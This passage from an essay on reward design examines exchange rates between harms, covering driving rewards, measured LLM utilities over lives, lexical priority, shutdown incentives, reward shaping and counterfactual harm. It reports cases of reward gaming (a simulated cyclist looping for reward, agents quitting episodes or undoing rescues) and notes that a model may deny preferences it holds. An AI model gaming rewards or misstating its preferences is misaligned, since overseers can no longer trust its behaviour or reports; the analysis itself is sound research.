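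The last two rewards rank the outcomes correctly, and the break-even formula shows how much risk they tolerate. For the intersection, the break-even risk of a crash is (0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5%. A car that crashed on nearly one crossing in six would do as well as one that never set off. Part of the reason is that the reward charges the parked car for waiting; without that charge the figure would be 7.3%. For the crowd it is 3.8%. (Knox and colleagues' appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, which leaves out the speed term, but their break-even figure matches the full penalty used here.)

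Converted to distances, these risks mean one collision every 0.11 km at the intersection and every 1.02 km in the crowd. Even the crowd figure allows 2,000 times as many collisions per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as those teenagers'. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since intersections and crowds are more dangerous per kilometre than open road, but a one-in-six risk of collision per crossing is unacceptable on any road. To match the drunk teenagers' collision rate, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of roughly 180,000 instead of 10.

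Low penalties have a practical use, because a car that is just beginning to learn crashes often, and if the penalty is high enough, it learns to stay still. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value. This separates what the designer wants from what helps the car learn, which published work rarely does. All eight teams that explained their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, and 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane. So the numbers probably don't reflect anyone's considered view of how bad a collision is, even though the car maximises them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous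 driving, though it based that judgement partly on earlier work.

### Exchange rates in language models

A driving reward is a formula, and its exchange rates follow by arithmetic. Nobody can read them off a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, but researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes and fit numbers to its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models. Each question described two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model would prefer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. It gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), and predicts how often the language model will choose *x* over *y*:

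P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a large gap into a probability near 1 and a gap of zero into a half.

The larger models gave quite coherent answers, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples forming a cycle (*x* chosen over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*). However, the fitted gaps reflect how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another, while severity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense depends on what risks it would accept. Mazeika and colleagues tested that separately by asking about lotteries. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

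For exchange rates, they asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one group that has the same utility as one life in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. They add that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

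The result is disturbing if it describes what the model would do, but there are reasons to doubt the figure of ten. When two groups' curves have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*, so halving the gap turns a rate of ten into about three without changing which group ranks higher. The model also chooses which state of the world it would prefer, without necessarily being told that the people in the other option die. It could treat the options as two pieces of news, in which case its answers would reveal little about whom it would sacrifice.

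Logarithmic curves also have odd consequences for risk. If they were true utilities for gambles, saving ten people for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between saving one and saving a hundred.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated software text. But the small gaps that determine exchange rates can change a lot even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is strong. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured those rates directly and reports what it calls cardinal instability. For one model, Qwen3-30B-MoE, changing the context of deployment shifted the median exchange rate by a factor of 2.47 when the model reasoned before answering, and 1.36 when it did not. The rate between money and lives varied by factors of 1.89 and 1.79. Shifts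 of this size would not turn a ten-to-one rate into an equal one, but they are large enough that any quoted rate should come with the setting that produced it.

Other studies also found that the answers depend on how researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models belong to the models or come from the survey's design, and found significant limitations in such surveys. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) looked at the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. Earlier research had used a prompt that asked "Should I pull the lever?", named the scenario without describing it and always put "Yes" before "No". Without these features, all four OpenAI models in the study converged on the answer that saves more lives.

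Coherent answers to one set of questions also don't guarantee coherent action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility measurements and found that saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. That correlation measures only their order, and the paper's main claim is that there is a gap between such utilities and what models do. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs designed for AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare. Mazeika and colleagues' evidence is mixed. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These studies support stable rankings in some settings much better than they support any particular exchange rate for a life.

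The models' choices about delay also differed from those of a standard reinforcement learning agent. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 immediately and another sum after one to 60 months, and its answers fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. If the weight after *n* steps were 1/(1 + 0.01*n*), a death 1,375 steps away would still count as much as about 68,000 cups of tea, instead of one cup. But the experiment concerned money, and a model may not discount deaths in the same way.

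### Choosing rates that nobody knows

Nobody knows how many scuffs equal a death, and a designer who writes down one million may be guessing. The usual reply is that everyone who acts under risk already relies on such an exchange rate, as people do when they drive to buy biscuits and governments do when they decide which roads are worth making safer. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, a figure for pricing reductions in small risks of death. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit for driving rewards partly because such figures exist. If a delivered cup of tea is worth $3, D is about 3.9 million at that value.

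The reply is right that a designer can't avoid the question by leaving death out of the reward, since that sets D at zero. But it overstates what choices reveal. Someone who makes tea at a one-in-ten-million risk of killing a guest, and refuses at one in 100,000, shows only that D lies between about 100,000 and ten million. Their other choices may imply a range that doesn't overlap with this one, in which case no single rate explains their behaviour.

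A precise value of D matters only if the robot faces risks for which the plausible values of D lead to different decisions. If every risk of death in the house is either below one in a billion or above one in a thousand, any D between a thousand and a billion leads to the same decisions about tea. The driving rewards were wrong by such large factors that the problem was clear without a precise penalty for a collision.

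A rate that seems reasonable for small risks may still be unacceptable for large ones. The Department of Transportation's figure doesn't imply that anyone may kill a person for $11.6 million. A scalar reward applies the same rate to every risk, up to certain death, because it weighs a death in proportion to its probability. With D at 3.9 million, the robot would kill someone to deliver four million cups of tea. If the supply of tea is unlimited, a designer who rejects that trade at any number of cups cannot express her view with a finite penalty.

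## Harms that no amount of lesser loss can outweigh

The robot would kill someone for four million cups of tea because every cup adds the same amount to its total. An ordinary utility function can avoid this if the value of tea levels off. If all the tea in the world is worth at most 100 and a death is worth −1,000, no quantity of tea makes up for a certain death. Discounting alone can produce such a cap, since one cup at every step forever is worth only 100 when γ is 0.99. But the robot would still accept up to a one-in-eleven risk of death for the full 100.

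A designer may want a stricter rule, under which no amount of tea justifies any increase in the risk of death. This is called *lexical priority*, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The robot compares the risk of death first, and compares tea only when two options carry exactly the same risk.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state an axiom they call Safety First. If *p* and *q* are lotteries over safe outcomes, then mixing any chance of the worst outcome into *p*, however small, makes it worse than *q*. The axiom contradicts continuity, which requires some probability at which a lottery between a cup of tea and a death is exactly as good as having neither. No such probability exists under Safety First, because the lottery is worse than having neither whenever it carries any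 risk of death, and better when the tea is certain. Completeness, transitivity and independence can still hold.

### Why real numbers run out

No cleverer assignment of numbers can preserve the lexical order. The proof goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu, and the usual reference is Debreu (1954), *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*. Dean gives it in a few lines in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides. Each option is described by a pair of numbers, the first for safety and the second for comfort, where 2 means tea and 1 means no tea. Suppose that a function *u* assigns every pair a real number and preserves the lexical order. At any safety level *a*, u(*a*, 2) is greater than u(*a*, 1), so there is a gap between them. If *b* is safer than *a*, then u(*b*, 1) is greater than u(*a*, 2), so the whole gap for *b* lies above the gap for *a*.

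Every gap contains a fraction of two whole numbers, and because the gaps don't overlap, each safety level needs its own fraction. An infinite numbered list can include every such fraction, but not every real number between 0 and 1. So if safety can take any value in that range, there are too few fractions, and *u* cannot exist.

The proof depends on having so many safety levels. Dean also shows that a utility function always exists when the options can go in a list, because each new option can take a number between those already in use. These numbers are only ordinal, meaning they show just the order of the options, so they don't determine which risks the robot should take.

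The mathematician Melvin Hausner found a solution, also in 1954. As Shakerinava and colleagues present his theorem, preferences that satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity still have an expected utility, but each outcome gets a list of numbers, and the agent compares two lists by the first entry where they differ. The lists are finite if there are finitely many outcomes, and two numbers are enough for a single worst outcome. A death gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome gets (0, *u*), where *u* is its ordinary utility. If tea has a utility of 1, a lottery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death and tea otherwise averages to (−0.001, 0.999). Doing nothing, at (0, 0), is better because its first entry is higher.

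The designer can add any multiple of the first number to the second, such as a penalty of a million per death, without changing how any two outcomes compare. The designer therefore doesn't have to set an exchange rate between the two numbers.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of events. In their version with one worst outcome, the lesser rewards may be discounted but the chance of death is not, so the robot would no longer have a reason to leave the gas on just because its owner would not die for half an hour. They also prove that lexical problems have a policy that never randomises and is optimal from every starting state. That proof assumes discounting at every level, so it does not cover the version with an undiscounted chance of death.

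Utility can also remain a single number if it can take values outside the real numbers. The reals are *Archimedean*: for any real number, some whole number is larger. A larger number system can include a number ω that is greater than every whole number, and a death can be given the utility −ω. The lottery above is then worth −0.001ω + 0.999, which is negative and would stay negative for any smaller risk above zero. Rizza constructs non-Archimedean utility functions for the lexical order on pairs and longer lists. In practice, a computer would probably store such a number as a pair.

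### How large a penalty has to be

The usual substitute is an ordinary reward with an enormous penalty for a death. For a finite set of policies this can work exactly. Let *B* be the difference between the highest and lowest expected return any policy can have when the penalty is left out, and let δ be the smallest difference in the chance of death between two policies that differ at all. The penalty *P* gives the lexical order if

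P > B/δ

Suppose a severe harm carries a penalty *P*, the risks of that harm under any two policies are either equal or differ by at least δ, and the policies' expected rewards from everything else differ by at most *B*. If *P*δ is greater than *B*, the safer policy always ranks higher, because it reduces the expected penalty by more than it can lose on everything else. If the two are equally safe, the expected penalties cancel and the ranking depends on the lesser rewards. With a *B* of 30 and a δ of one in a million, any penalty above 30 million is enough.

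δ depends on the environment, so a penalty that works in one house may be too small in another. Suppose someone dies only if two independent safety devices both fail, each with a chance of one in a million. Two policies may then differ in their risk of death by one in a trillion, in which case the penalty has to exceed 30 trillion.

If policies can randomise, there is no smallest difference in risk between them. Suppose the robot can do nothing, use a safe electric kettle for a return of 1, or use a leaky gas hob, which is faster and returns 3 but has a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Without randomising, the bound on the penalty is 3,000. With a penalty of 4,000, the hob has an expected return of −1, and the order is kettle, nothing, hob, as lexical priority requires. But a policy that uses the hob one time in ten and the kettle otherwise returns 0.8, which beats doing nothing, although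 doing nothing is safer. Raising the penalty to 40,000 corrects this case, but a policy that uses the hob one time in a hundred then returns 0.62. For every finite penalty, some mixture of hob and kettle wrongly ranks above doing nothing.

The right policy still comes out best, because a mixture's return is the average of its parts' returns, so always using the kettle beats every mixture with the hob. In a finite decision process, a finite penalty can therefore make the right policy optimal but still rank policies in the wrong order. As with the robot that broke its owner's wrist, this matters when training stops short of the optimum.

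If actions vary continuously, even the best action under a finite penalty can differ from the one lexical priority requires. Suppose the robot can carry tea at any speed *v* between 0 and 1, and that the delivery is worth *v* and carries a risk of death of *v*² in a million. If a death carries a penalty of *P*, the return is highest at a speed of 1,000,000/(2*P*). With a penalty of ten million the robot moves at 0.05, and with a billion it moves at 0.0005. Lexical priority requires it never to move. Many people will think that the finite penalty gives the better answer here.

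Large penalties are also hard to learn from. If a policy has a one-in-a-million risk of death per run and the penalty is 30 million, the penalty averages 30 per run, but almost every run incurs no penalty. Estimating that average to within about the value of one cup of tea would take some 900 million runs if the estimate relied on trial runs alone.

An infinite penalty for death avoids the need to choose a size, but it prevents the robot from distinguishing between small and large risks. Any chance of death multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so a policy with a one-in-a-billion risk ties with one that kills for certain. If every available policy carries some risk, the robot has no reason to prefer any of them. A utility of −ω avoids this problem because a 0.1% chance of death contributes −0.001ω, which is greater than the −0.5ω from a 50% chance.

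### Priority in published reward schemes

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses finite weights to obtain priority. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. His agent has five separate scores: for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅ in decreasing order and minimum gaps between some of them. The gap between the last two is

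α₄ > (2B/|c|) α₅

Here task utility lies between −*B* and *B*, so its span is 2*B*, and |*c*| corresponds to δ. The condition protects against irreversible effects only if they score at least |*c*|.

With *B* at 1 and |*c*| at 0.01, the weights 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. A message scores 1 for truth if it is true and −1 if it is false, so sending a message known to be false instead of a true one lowers the weighted total by 404, more than all the lower-ranked scores together can make up for. But if the agent is 99.9% sure that a message is true, the risk of falsehood lowers the expected total by only 0.4, and the gain on the task can be as high as 2. The weights therefore put truth ahead of the task when the agent knows what is true, but let it trade some risk of falsehood for a gain on the task when it is unsure.

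Nayebi's guarantee for agents that act over many rounds requires much more. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the first four weights plus *B* times the fifth. The margin for irreversible effects is less than α₄, and *M* is more than four times α₄ because the three weights above it are larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. At γ = 1/9, a reward two steps away counts for about an eightieth of its value. Nayebi suggests larger gaps between the weights for agents with a γ close to 1, but raising the weights also raises *M*. An agent with a higher γ might still behave well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

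A simpler scheme fails for a different reason. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to write research proposals from what the paper calls lexicographic rewards. A second language model checks each proposal against nine yes-or-no items. Five primary items cover scientific rigour, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary items cover layout, writing, innovation and length. According to the printed formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary items gets one point for each primary item it meets and nothing for secondary items. Any other proposal gets one point for every item it meets, primary or secondary.

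| Primary items met | Secondary items met | Reward as printed | 5 per primary item, 1 per secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |

Under this formula, the highest reward goes to a proposal that fails two of the primary items. Meeting one of them would lower its reward from 7 to 4, and even a perfect proposal gets only 5. Below the threshold, the primary items have no priority, since innovation counts as much as feasibility. The formula is probably not just a misprint, because the explanation in words matches it, though the code may differ. The last column shows that a finite weight would have been enough. The secondary items add up to at most 4, so giving each primary item 5 points puts every possible checklist in lexical order.

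The paper reports that the trained model does well on rigour and less well on innovation and length, and explains this as the expected result of prioritising. The formula doesn't support that explanation. Before training, the model's first drafts met on average about one of the five primary items, so training must have started mostly in the range where the formula counts all nine items equally. After training and one round of revision, the average was still 3.2 of the five. The improvement over the untrained model may be real, but a reward that simply counted items could also have produced it.

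### Infinite gaps and the off switch

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for lexical priority in the design of AI systems that people can switch off. They want a robot that shuts down when told to, never causes its own shutdown, and otherwise does its tasks well. They assume that preferences about shutdown and tasks are independent, so the utility is the sum of the task's value and a bonus for obeying the shutdown command.

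The bonus for obeying must exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus above 10 is enough for one task, but three tasks need a bonus above 30. Since the number of tasks has no fixed limit, Benavoli and colleagues consider an infinite bonus but reject it because the robot could no longer compare two ways of obeying. They settle on two levels, with obedience first and the task second.

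The word "requires" in their title is stronger than this argument supports. If the number of tasks is limited, or discounting caps their total value, a finite bonus gives the same order. Benavoli and colleagues prove that their finite bonus and two-level utility represent the same preferences in the basic case.

Their proposal works as well as it does partly because their model treats obedience as yes-or-no. All the ways of obeying tie at the first level, so the robot chooses between them by how well they serve the task. A real robot might be able to raise the chance that a shutdown command reaches it from 99.99% to 99.991%. If the first level measures that chance, the improvement takes priority over every task, and the robot could keep testing the button instead of working. Benavoli and colleagues think that "shut down when told" is still much easier to put first than "do not kill", because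 the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

### Should a death come first?

The argument for giving a death lexical priority has two premises. The first is that one death is worse than any number of scuffed walls. The second is that if no number of scuffs can outweigh a death, no number can outweigh an increase in the chance of one. A robot that acts on both premises must minimise the risk of death before it considers walls or tea.

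The second premise is more doubtful, because someone who accepts the first can still take small risks if they hold that the badness of scuffs levels off. A defender of the second premise can reply that a robot that accepts a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone for each cup of tea will almost certainly have killed someone by the five-millionth cup, so accepting every risk looks much like trading a life for five million cups. But the people who run these risks may also be the people who drink the tea. Each of them could sensibly accept a tiny risk for their own benefit, whereas nobody could sensibly accept being killed so that others can have tea.

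Lexical priority protects against some mistakes in the reward. If a designer makes tea a thousand times too valuable, an ordinary agent will take roughly a thousand times the risk to deliver it, but a lexical agent will still choose the option with the lower risk. The drawback is that estimates of risk decide the lexical agent's choice whenever they differ at all, even if the difference is in the ninth decimal place and almost certainly noise.

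A more basic objection, from Benavoli and colleagues, is that a robot under a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out to fetch a coffee, because every drive has some chance of killing someone. Refusing also carries risk, since the owner may then drive herself. A robot that put the risk of death first would look for whatever lowered it most, perhaps following its owner around with a fire blanket. It would make tea only when doing so was exactly as safe as the safest alternative, which would hardly ever happen in a house full of small risks. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexical objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are ruled out, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

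A further objection is the spectrum argument. It starts with a list of ten harms, from a death to a mild headache, each only slightly less bad than the one before. For each harm after the first, it seems plausible that 100 people suffering it is worse than one person suffering the harm before it. Replacing each harm in turn with 100 of the next converts one death into 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, headaches after nine steps. If each step makes things worse, transitivity implies that this many headaches are worse than one death. Alastair Norcross accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Larry Temkin uses such sequences to question whether "worse than" is transitive.

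Anyone who defends lexical priority and keeps transitivity has to reject one of the steps. If only death counts at the first level, the robot would let a million people fall into permanent comas to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of a single death. If comas count at the first level too, the same problem arises for whatever comes just below them. The alternative is to say the total badness of headaches levels off as their number grows, but the last headache hurts as much as the first, and the person who has it could fairly ask why it counts for less.

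A designer can soften lexical priority by having the robot ignore risks below a threshold. If it ignores any risk below one in a million, it can make tea and drive. But 10,000 cups of tea, each with a risk of 0.9 in a million, add up to a risk of nearly 1%, so the designer has to decide whether the threshold applies to a cup, a day or a lifetime.

She could instead let the robot consider every option whose risk is within one in a million of the safest option's. Say three routes have risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in a million, and the riskier routes are faster. The robot takes the middle route, because the fastest is over the limit of 2.0. If the safest route closes, the limit rises to 2.6 and the robot switches to the fastest, even though it was not going to take the closed route. An agent that maximises a fixed utility would switch like this only to break a tie.

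Alex Voorhoeve's theory of *limited aggregation* has a similar structure, but starts from the claims of the people affected. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to lose, and weaker claims can be added together against a stronger one only if each is strong enough to be relevant to it. Many people who would each lose a leg may together outweigh one person who would die, but no number of people with headaches can, because a headache is too minor to be relevant to a death. The theory matches what many people think about both the ends of the spectrum and each step along it.

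For a robot, the theory also needs a rule about risk. If somebody with a one-in-a-million risk of death has as strong a claim as somebody who will certainly die, the theory again forbids driving for coffee. If the claim weakens as the probability falls, it may become weak enough for coffee to be relevant to it. Either way, comparing harms two at a time can produce a cycle: each step down the spectrum makes things worse, yet the headaches at the end are less bad than the death at the start. Hausner's theorem assumes transitivity, so adding more levels to the utility doesn't help. The robot would have to work out again which claims are relevant for each set of options.

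## Neutral outcomes, the zero point and harm as a comparison

To say what somebody stands to lose, we have to compare two outcomes. Most of the examples so far have given doing nothing a value of 0, tea a positive value and injuries negative values. But the zero point of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is arbitrary, so the sign of a number doesn't show whether an outcome is good or bad. The sign of a reward can still change what an agent does when a task can end, because it can give the agent a reason to prolong the task or finish it sooner.

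### What a reward of zero means

In the earlier example, subtracting 2 from every reward made the robot take the route along the wall because it was shorter. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* at every step changes every return by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. If an episode ends after T steps, its return changes by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or by cT without discounting. A positive constant therefore favours long episodes, and a negative one favours short ones.

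Suppose the owner is ten steps away, delivering the tea gives a reward of 5, the robot can quit at any time for a reward of 0, and there is no discounting. The robot delivers the tea. To make it hurry, a designer then subtracts 1 per step. Delivery now totals 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot quits at once, as it would with any step penalty above 0.5. If it cannot quit, but dropping the cup ends the episode with a reward of −3, it drops the cup on its first step, because −3 − 1 = −4 is better than −5. If the designer instead adds 1 per step, the robot does best by wandering around the house for as long as possible.

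This happens because the reward after an episode ends is 0, whether or not anybody chose that number. We can picture the end as a state that the robot never leaves, with a reward of 0 at every step. If the designer subtracts 1 there as well, the ranking doesn't change. With γ at 0.9, quitting then returns −10 and delivery returns 5 × 0.9⁹ − 10, or about −8.1, so delivery still leads by about 1.9. A reward of 0 therefore means "as good as the episode being over", which agrees with the fifth axiom, where the empty history has utility 0.

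Some learning algorithms get the zero point wrong by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a network estimates how likely it is that an expert produced a given action, and a formula turns that estimate into a reward. One common formula takes the logarithm of the estimate, so the reward is never positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) explains that, regardless of what the expert did, an agent with this reward tends to end the episode as soon as it can, while formulas that give only positive rewards make it carry on for as long as it can.

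*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, isolates a bias towards finishing early in an environment with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and finish early. An algorithm with this bias does well if every reward is −1 and badly if every reward is +1, so an engineer who tried only the −1 version would think it worked. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) removes the bias by learning a separate reward for the state after an episode ends, so that the expert's behaviour determines whether ending is good.

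Human comparisons can also fail to determine the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that a function learned from such comparisons fits the data equally well after a constant is added to it. But if an agent uses that function as its reward, the constant can change whether the agent gets more reward by finishing its task or by continuing. Reward models for chatbots similarly have an undetermined constant for each prompt.

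### Changes that leave the goal alone

The designer still needs a way to hurry the robot along without changing its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found one, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

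Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the discounted total over T steps as γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in a task that never ends, provided the potentials are bounded, because discounting shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to 0. In both cases, all policies that start in the same state gain or lose the same amount, even if the designer chose the potentials badly.

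In the house example, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the owner, and γ = 1. Each step towards the owner adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. Delivery returns 5 + 10 = 15. Quitting at the start raises the potential from −10 to 0 and so returns 10, which means delivery still returns 5 more than quitting.

A reward for progress towards a goal must be paired with a penalty for moving away from it. An early program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Ng and colleagues trace well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences in potential.

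The potential must also be 0 at the end. Suppose the spot outside the owner's door has a potential of 8 and keeps it if the robot quits there. Quitting at the door is then worth 8 and delivering is worth 5, so the robot stops outside instead of delivering the tea. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that engineers commonly split training into finite episodes, which may end in states with any potential.

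Adding a constant is a special case of shaping. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.9, F is −1 at every step, which is the time penalty. Because the end has a potential of 0, F on the last step is −10, the discounted total of a −1 penalty on that step and every step after it, forever. The designer who made the robot quit had left out this final penalty.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other reward added to transitions can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore has to know something about the environment. For example, a penalty of 0.4 per step leaves the best policy unchanged when the owner is ten steps away, but changes it when she is twenty steps away.

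Shaping also means that a reward of 0 does not by itself make an outcome neutral. By choosing potentials, a designer can give almost any single transition a reward of 0, or of 1,000, without changing which policies are better than others. Shaping does not change how acting one way compares with acting another from the same state, so an outcome can still be neutral compared with an alternative.

### Bad outcomes and harmful actions

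Harm is comparative in the same way. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though the remaining half is still good to have. Surgery that saves a patient's life but leaves a scar probably doesn't harm the patient overall, although the scar itself is bad.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a formula. They start from the *counterfactual comparative account*, which holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Their version compares the action with a chosen default action:

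harm = expected value of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the actual action)

Both utilities belong to the same person in the same circumstances. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The table shows what happens to 100 patients under each treatment.

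| | 50 who would live untreated | 50 who would die untreated | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 live | 30 live, 20 die | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 live, 10 die | 40 live, 10 die | 80 |

Both treatments give 80% survival, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. With no treatment as the default and survival worth 1, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 in both cases, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this difference always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

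A clinical trial could not establish the figure of 0.1, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would live untreated and those who would die. If only patients who would have died anyway had the allergy, the survival rates would not change, but the harm would be 0. The harm would be 0.2 if only patients who would have lived had it.

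One way to make an agent avoid harm is to subtract a penalty from its utility, giving U − λ × harm, where λ is the extra weight on harm. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which researchers had fitted to trial data, setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

The penalty looks less attractive when the two treatments save different numbers of people. Suppose a new version of treatment 2 kills only 5% of patients and cures the rest. Its expected harm is 0.025, so with λ at 10 it scores 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, against 0.80 for treatment 1. The agent chooses treatment 1, and 15 more patients in every hundred die. A patient who does not know which group she is in would surely ask for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues can reply that doctors prefer treatment 1 when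 survival is equal, and that this preference requires only a small λ. With the original treatments, doctors could do better than either choice if a test showed who would live untreated. They could give those patients treatment 1 and everyone else treatment 2. Then 90 patients in every hundred would survive, rather than 80, and nobody would be harmed.

### Objectives that depend only on what happened

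Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Ordinary rewards, including those learned from human feedback, are factual. In the example, a designer could imitate harm aversion by penalising a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. But if the treatments' effects were swapped, the same reward would lead doctors to choose the treatment that now killed people who would otherwise have lived.

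Their theorem generalises this. For any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising the objective can be *strictly harmful*, even if the agent is retrained. That is, the agent may choose an action even though another has at least as much expected utility for the user and less expected harm.

The theorem assumes that the user cares about outcomes as well as actions. For the default action and at least two others, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of any other. The proof covers only single decisions in which no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. It shows that a bad change exists, but not that one is likely. The penalised utility is never strictly harmful after such a change, but an agent can calculate it only with a correct causal model of the new situation.

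Penalising risk does not solve the problem either. In another example from the same paper, an assistant manages an investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An agent that penalises variance never adds the $10, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the agent cancels the investment, because the penalty counts the market's swings as if the agent had caused them.

These points are compatible with using a single number, since utility minus a penalty for harm is also a single number. But that number depends on something that did not happen, which no record of states and actions contains.

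### Choosing what to compare with

A designer who cannot list everything the robot might damage faces the same choice of baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, have the agent maximise

r(s, a) − β · d(s′, baseline)

where *d* measures how far the new state is from a baseline state and β sets the size of the penalty. They tested several baselines in small grid worlds.

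The starting state is a natural baseline, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Under two of the three distance measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt so that the person could not eat it.

Comparing outcomes with a world in which the agent never acts removes the incentive to interfere, but gives the agent an incentive to undo its own good results. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A hospital robot with the same incentive might save a patient and then kill them, because the patient would have died without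 it.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so once the agent rescues a vase, the next baseline includes the intact vase. The agent must also predict the later effects of both acting and doing nothing. Otherwise, it could put a vase on the belt without being penalized when the vase later breaks. The penalty still depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the penalty would not discourage the agent from spilling it.

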